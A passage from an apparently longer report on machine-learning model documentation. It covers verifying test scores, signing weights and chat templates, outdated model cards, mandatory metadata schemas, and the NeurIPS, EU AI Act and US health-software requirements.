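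Reruns also need the test data. Anyone can repeat LeafNet's test on the TomatoLeaf photographs, but only CropDoc's developer has the photographs from the 12 farms. The repository could mark CropDoc's 91% as unverified. It could instead test the model on other photographs, but the new score wouldn't confirm the old one.

A successful rerun can still be misleading. If LeafNet's developer had trained it on the test photographs, every rerun on them would reproduce the inflated score. Testing it on new photographs would be more likely to reveal the problem.

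### Signatures

A signature ties a statement to a particular file and signer. Software computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The developer signs the digest with a secret key, and users can compute the digest of their own copy and check that it matches.

*Sentry* (2025) presents a system that does this for both models and datasets. The system computes the digests on the graphics processor, where the model is already loaded, and creates signatures through Sigstore, a service that links them to the signer's identity. Anyone who downloads LeafNet could then tell whether an intruder had swapped the weights.

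A model's signature should cover both its weights and its chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points to attacks that hide malicious instructions in the template without changing the weights.

Compressed copies are harder to authenticate because quantization changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* proposes that users repeat the compression and check that they get exactly the same file. This works only if the process gives the same result every time or the developer has recorded the software environment, and neither is current practice.

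When a model runs on a company's servers, users can't inspect its files. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which secure hardware computes a digest of the weights at startup. The hardware then signs a statement that links each output to that digest, the input and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). A tester could use these statements to show which version of a hosted model received a score.

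A signature lets users verify who made a claim and that nobody has edited it since, but not whether the claim is true. If LeafNet's developer signs a record that lists the model's accuracy as 94%, the model may still score 84%. The signature does make it harder for the developer to deny having made the claim.

### Outdated cards

A record that is correct when its developer writes it can also become false later. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200,000 sets of changes to over 50,000 models on Hugging Face. Developers edited the configuration and tokenizer files as well as the cards, and a change to either kind of file can alter a model's output. Hugging Face lets developers mark a stable version with a tag such as "v1.0". The study covered only about 1,200 such releases, which suggests that few developers use tags.

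A site can detect outdated scores by storing the digest of the tested files beside each score. If LeafNet's developer uploads new weights, the stored digest no longer matches the files, and the site can mark the 94% as a result for an earlier version. This method will sometimes flag a score that is still right, since a small change to a file may not affect accuracy. Flagging any card that is older than the model's files is simpler but unreliable, because a developer who corrects a spelling mistake makes the whole card look current.

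Chae and colleagues propose fields for the card's version, its last update and its next scheduled review. They also want developers to repeat safety tests after any significant modification, and would bar developers of derivative models from copying the original's safety card word for word. Someone still has to decide which modifications are significant, because a digest shows that a file has changed but not how much the model's behaviour has changed.

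Some facts go out of date without any change to the package. Researchers may discover that thousands of the TomatoLeaf photographs have the wrong labels, which would cast doubt on LeafNet's training and its score. Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021) built a system for such cases, described in *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*. Data owners sign statements about the quality of their datasets, and model developers sign a list of the datasets they used. A website then lets users check whether anyone has since discredited a dataset on the list. If LeafNet's developer left a dataset off the list, users would get no warning about it.

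## Requiring a schema: rules, incentives and costs

A repository can check a record only if a developer has filled one in, and most repositories leave that to the developer. Xiu and colleagues wanted to make a common structure compulsory, but they did not spell out why compulsion is needed. The argument would run roughly as follows:

1. People choosing a model need largely the same facts about every candidate.
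2. Developers bear the cost of writing those facts down, while other people get most of the benefit, so developers write too little.
3. Voluntary templates leave large gaps.
4. A repository can cheaply check each record when a developer uploads it.

A repository should therefore refuse packages without a complete record. Each of the four claims is partly true, and the exceptions affect what a repository should require.

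Users share a few needs, such as knowing a model's task, licence and size, but their other needs differ. The first claim therefore supports making those shared fields compulsory more than it supports making the full card compulsory.

Whether a model card is worth writing depends on how many people read it. Suppose a card takes 40 minutes to write and saves each reader five minutes. If everyone's time counts equally, the card makes up for the time spent writing it once it has eight readers. A popular model's card reaches that number almost at once, but the card for a student's class project may never reach it.

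Users seem to accept models with blank fields, as the popularity of SpanBERT, which has no card, suggests. If they avoided such models, any developer with a good test score would publish the score, and no rule would be needed.

Strong evidence shows that voluntary templates leave gaps, and in 2022 the gaps were growing. Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards containing a given section was falling for five of the seven kinds of section. It was rising only for training, by about 0.2% a week, and for environmental impact. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline may have come more from new developers leaving sections out than from established developers who had stopped writing them. Even among the 90 popular cards that Mehraj and colleagues read in 2025, only 15 described ways to misuse the model and eight dealt with privacy.

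Checking at upload is cheap, but it covers only the form of a record and not its truth.

### Whether a card attracts users

Requiring documentation would matter less if good documentation brought developers more users. Liang and colleagues tested this in November 2022 by adding detailed cards to 42 models on Hugging Face. The models were among the site's 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had no card or one of at most 100 words. For comparison, they randomly chose 92 other models that met the same conditions and left their documentation unchanged.

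They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards appeared. Each model's downloads were divided by its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate. The effect of the cards is then:

effect = (change for models with new cards) − (change for comparison models)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a quiet week on the site. The cards went up in two batches, a week apart. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

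| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Models with new cards | 26 | 16 |
| Change in their downloads | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) |
| Change for comparison models | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) | No significant change |

The cards had no visible effect in the first, larger batch but a big effect in the second. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models went through the same holiday. Chance is at least as plausible, because the second batch had only 16 models, and two or three that became popular for other reasons could account for much of the rise.

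Downloads are also an imperfect measure of good documentation. A clear card should put off people the model doesn't suit, which would lower the count but help everyone involved. And a Hugging Face employee wrote these cards with some care, whereas a developer required to write one before uploading a model may do the minimum.

A card might bring a developer more users, but the evidence is too limited for a repository to rely on that incentive. Liang and colleagues themselves call for larger randomized studies.

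### Prompting developers as they work

A milder alternative to a rule is software that prompts developers while they still remember what they did. Bhat and colleagues built such a tool, DocML, for JupyterLab, where data scientists write and run code in documents called notebooks. DocML displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each section, and links to good examples. It connects parts of the card to the code they describe, and lists any empty sections when the user exports the card.

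The researchers tested the tool with 16 people who had all shared a model before, randomly split into two groups of eight. Both groups learned about the model card proposal, but only one got the tool. Each person received a notebook with two candidate models and an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose a model and complete its documentation, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

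Three people in the DocML group wrote about ethics, noting for example that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs. Nobody in the other group did. But one of the three couldn't open the tool until the end of the second task because of a technical fault, so DocML can hardly explain that person's section. Even counting all three, the result could easily be luck. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics without DocML, a random split would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten.

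The DocML tool did not make the cards more accurate. Each group of eight people had 24 contradictions to find, and the group with DocML fixed nine while the group without it fixed ten. DocML was more useful for keeping the card and the notebook consistent. Six of the eight people without it corrected one and left the other wrong, compared with two of the eight who had it.

An hour-long lab study is a poor test of prompts, as Bhat and colleagues acknowledge, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards. Over months of ordinary work, prompts could have more effect, or people could learn to ignore them. The participants also wanted to rename and reorder the sections, which a common structure would not allow. DocML may lead some developers to think about more than accuracy, but there is little reason to expect prompts alone to give a repository complete and uniform records.

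### Degrees of compulsion

A repository has options between a suggestion and a ban. Suppose that CropDoc's developer leaves the training-data field blank:

| Measure | What happens to CropDoc | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Default template | Its page shows an empty heading | The developer can ignore or delete the heading |
| Warning | The developer sees a message, and users may see a label | People get used to warnings |
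| Lower visibility | It appears below models with complete records | Users may miss a good model |
| Refused upload | It stays off the site until the field has an entry | Developers may enter filler or go elsewhere |

Hugging Face mostly uses milder measures, such as a template and warnings about cards that lack metadata. It can also reject an invalid value, such as a licence that is not on its list. Blank fields already make a model somewhat harder to find, because a search filtered by licence leaves out models with no licence entry.

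Smaller repositories that review their submissions, such as MHub.ai and the BioImage Model Zoo, are stricter. A company that controls a whole catalogue could be just as strict, but it may not make the effort. Mehraj and colleagues read ten cards from Google's Model Garden and found that only basic model details were consistently present.

Refusing uploads with blank fields gets the fields filled in, but not necessarily with anything useful. When Hugging Face enforced headings on dataset cards, most of the sections about how the data was made stayed empty. A ban on empty sections would probably have produced filler. Even voluntary cards contain plenty of it. Liang and colleagues found general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is not meant for production use, in 89% of the limitations sections of cards for the 100 most-downloaded models.

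The wording of a field can reduce this problem. Bhat and colleagues contrast two cards from Salesforce, a business software company. In the ethics section of one, the company stated little except that it had left out demographic data to avoid bias. In the other, for a text generator called CTRL, it described its steps against misuse and named an outside group that had evaluated the model before release. Both cards would satisfy a required field called "ethical considerations". A field called "outside evaluators", with `none` as a permitted entry, would distinguish them.

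Letting developers enter `withheld` or `unknown` also makes filler less tempting. CropDoc's developer, for example, could publish at once and would have no reason to invent an answer. Some developers will enter `unknown` everywhere, but users can at least exclude those models from a search.

Strict rules may also drive developers to sites with looser ones. No study has measured how many would leave. Hugging Face is partly protected by its size, because a developer who moves to a less popular site loses most of the audience. A new repository lacks that advantage and would have to keep its demands low. The risk would shrink if several large sites adopted the same core requirements, since developers would then gain little by moving.

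A sensible combination would be to refuse an upload only when it lacks facts that every developer knows or that software can fill in, such as the task, the licence and the size. Models missing other information could appear lower in search results. Test scores could stay optional, as in the schema for LeafNet and CropDoc, provided any reported score comes with its evaluation conditions.

### The NeurIPS rule for datasets

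The rule at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, applies to authors wherever they host their files. Anyone who submits a dataset to the conference's Evaluations and Datasets Track must include a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format for dataset metadata. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that this description must now also contain "Responsible AI" fields, which cover matters such as the dataset's limitations, possible biases and intended use.

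The NeurIPS organizers have tried to limit the work. According to their hosting guidelines, four sites (Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML) fill in the core fields automatically. Authors add the rest by hand. An early version of the guidelines listed 20 Responsible AI fields, from the demographics of the people who labelled the data to a maintenance plan. By May 2026 the organizers had settled on a minimal set, provided an online editor, and allowed authors to link to a section of their paper where necessary. Linking saves time, but software can't search the linked text.

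NeurIPS's penalties depend on the problem. A validator checks whether the file has the right format and the required fields, and whether software can load the data. If the file is invalid or reviewers cannot access the data, NeurIPS may reject the submission without review. If only the Responsible AI fields are missing, reviewers see a flag. Accepted datasets must be public by the deadline for the final paper, or the conference may remove the work from its proceedings.

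A metadata requirement probably works better at NeurIPS than it would on an open repository. Authors want a NeurIPS publication enough to spend an hour on metadata, and entering filler is risky because expert reviewers will read it. Someone who uploads a free model to Hugging Face has no comparable incentive, and nobody could review three million cards by hand.

The rule covers datasets, so it does not directly make model records more complete. But it shows that several repositories can support one format while keeping their own websites. It also helps with the description of data, one of the weakest parts of model documentation. If LeafNet's developer names a dataset that has a complete Croissant file, users can look up how its creators collected and labelled the photographs, and the developer does not have to repeat that information.

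### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to document them. Providers must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, or to national authorities. They must also give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

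A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, contains a Model Documentation Form that providers can use to document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them. It covers each model's architecture, size, inputs and outputs, licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Each item is labelled with who is entitled to see it. The form is probably the closest thing in law to the common structure that Xiu and colleagues proposed, but it does little for someone browsing a repository, because companies do not have to publish it and the code only encourages them to consider making some of the information public. Providers can also comply without the form. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and companies that have not signed can document their models in their own layout.

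This arrangement deals with the objection that documentation would expose trade secrets, because a company can tell a regulator how it filtered its data without telling its competitors. But outsiders can't use confidential records to compare models, or even check how complete the records are.

The public summary of training content is more useful. The Commission's template requires companies to name the large public datasets they used and list the main websites they collected text or images from, with a shorter list for small companies. A reader could learn from two summaries that both models were trained on the same public dataset. But the summaries are mostly descriptive and may not give the exact version of a dataset or the rules used to filter it.

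Most packages on a repository fall outside these duties. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate text, speech, images or video and was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. LeafNet, which only labels photographs, would not qualify. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold excludes nearly all fine-tuned and compressed versions.

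Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties towards authorities and other companies if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, and even exempt providers must publish the training summary. A repository could offer a similar incentive by requiring less paperwork from developers who make information public.

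The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them since August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A repository could do the same by applying a new schema to new uploads at once and giving existing packages a deadline.

### The US rule for health software

American regulators came closer than European ones to requiring a model card, and are about to abandon the rule. It applies to certified health-record software, which hospitals need to take part in certain programmes of Medicare, the public health insurer. Since January 2025, makers of such software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it includes, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built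 and paid for the tool, whom it is meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the maker will monitor it.

The rule covered certified software, which supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. Its stated aim was to give clinical users a consistent set of basic information about every algorithm, much as a repository's schema would.

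The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalized a rule on October 26, 2026 that withdraws the model-card requirement. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, so the source attributes are still compulsory as of early December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reported, but the final rule removes 14.

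ONC's main reason for the change was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for other rules. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software.

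Both sides have a point. ONC had promised information for clinical users, and by that standard the cards did badly. But choosing between products falls to other people in the hospital, who need the information once, before they sign a contract. Counting how often clinicians open the cards would therefore miss most of the cards' value. A repository could make the same mistake if it judged its schema by how many visitors read the full record.

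The two savings estimates for HTI-5 cover the whole package of changes, so neither shows what the model cards cost. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the official estimate of $1.55 billion for the final rule. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) estimated that the earlier proposal would save developers 1.4 million hours in the first year, or about 4,000 hours per developer.

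The cards never allowed open comparison. When the original rule came out, Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to make the information available to a limited set of identified users. A hospital could read about the tools in its existing software but might have to ask a rival vendor for the equivalent record.

From December 28, hospitals that want the information will have to demand it themselves. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small clinic may not have the bargaining power. If each buyer draws up its own list, vendors will face many formats instead of one, and the records will become harder to compare.

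The table shows where each requirement stands in early December 2026.

| Requirement | Status | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face model card | Optional | Everyone, if the developer writes one |
| MHub.ai metadata | Required for every model | Everyone |
| NeurIPS dataset metadata | Required for dataset submissions | Reviewers, then everyone once the dataset is public |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Authorities and, in part, companies that use the model |
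| EU summary of training content | Required for new general-purpose models | Everyone |
| US source attributes | Required until December 28 | Users of the certified software |

The broadest legal requirements produce records that are confidential, restricted or mostly descriptive. Only MHub.ai requires model documentation to follow a schema and be public, and it covers a small collection in one field.

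### Lists that grow

Any required list attracts additions. Researchers have already proposed extending the original model card to cover hardware, usability and safety tests.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) proposes a security section that would describe how attractive the model is to attackers, where its data came from, what protections it has, how the developer prevents people from stealing the model or extracting its training data, and whether anyone has tested its defences. Only seven of the 90 cards that Mehraj and colleagues read had any information on security. In a survey that Appel cites, 24% of the practitioners interviewed had not heard of any of the common attacks on machine-learning systems that they were asked about.

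Some of the proposed facts would not apply to many packages. Appel wants developers to state how many queries a user may send in a given time, which makes sense for a model on a company's server. LeafNet runs on the user's own computer, so it has no such limit to report. A schema can require the field only for hosted models, but each such condition makes the form harder to design and understand.

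More seriously, Appel warns that a public list of a model's protections could help attackers, and that the person who writes the card may not know the answers and may enter something false. A repository could reduce the first risk by asking in public only whether someone has tested the model's security, who did it and when, and leaving the details for private requests. It should also accept `unknown` as an answer. Appel also concedes that developers neglect the existing standards. Neither step helps with that, and a longer list could well make it worse.

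Each addition seems to take little time on a single card, so the total is easy to overlook. At 40 minutes each, writing full cards for all 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work. The actual figure would be lower, because many models already have usable cards and software could draft parts of the others. Much of the remaining effort would still go into models that almost nobody uses.

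The requirement would burden small developers most, because they have no staff to write documentation. The simplest way to protect them is to link the requirement to a model's popularity. Erfan and colleagues found that only about 3% of the site's models have more than 100 downloads. Writing full cards for those models would take about 64,000 hours. Nobody knows at upload which models will become popular, so a site could require the short core from everyone and give developers a month to complete the rest once a model passes the threshold.

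A repository could also test whether a field is useful before requiring it for everyone. Appel suggests that an organization make the security section compulsory for only some employees, attack both groups' systems in the same ways, and compare how often the attacks succeed. A repository could run a similar trial for other fields. For example, it could require a randomly chosen half of new uploads to state how much memory the model needs, then check how many entries are accurate and whether fewer users ask what machine they need.
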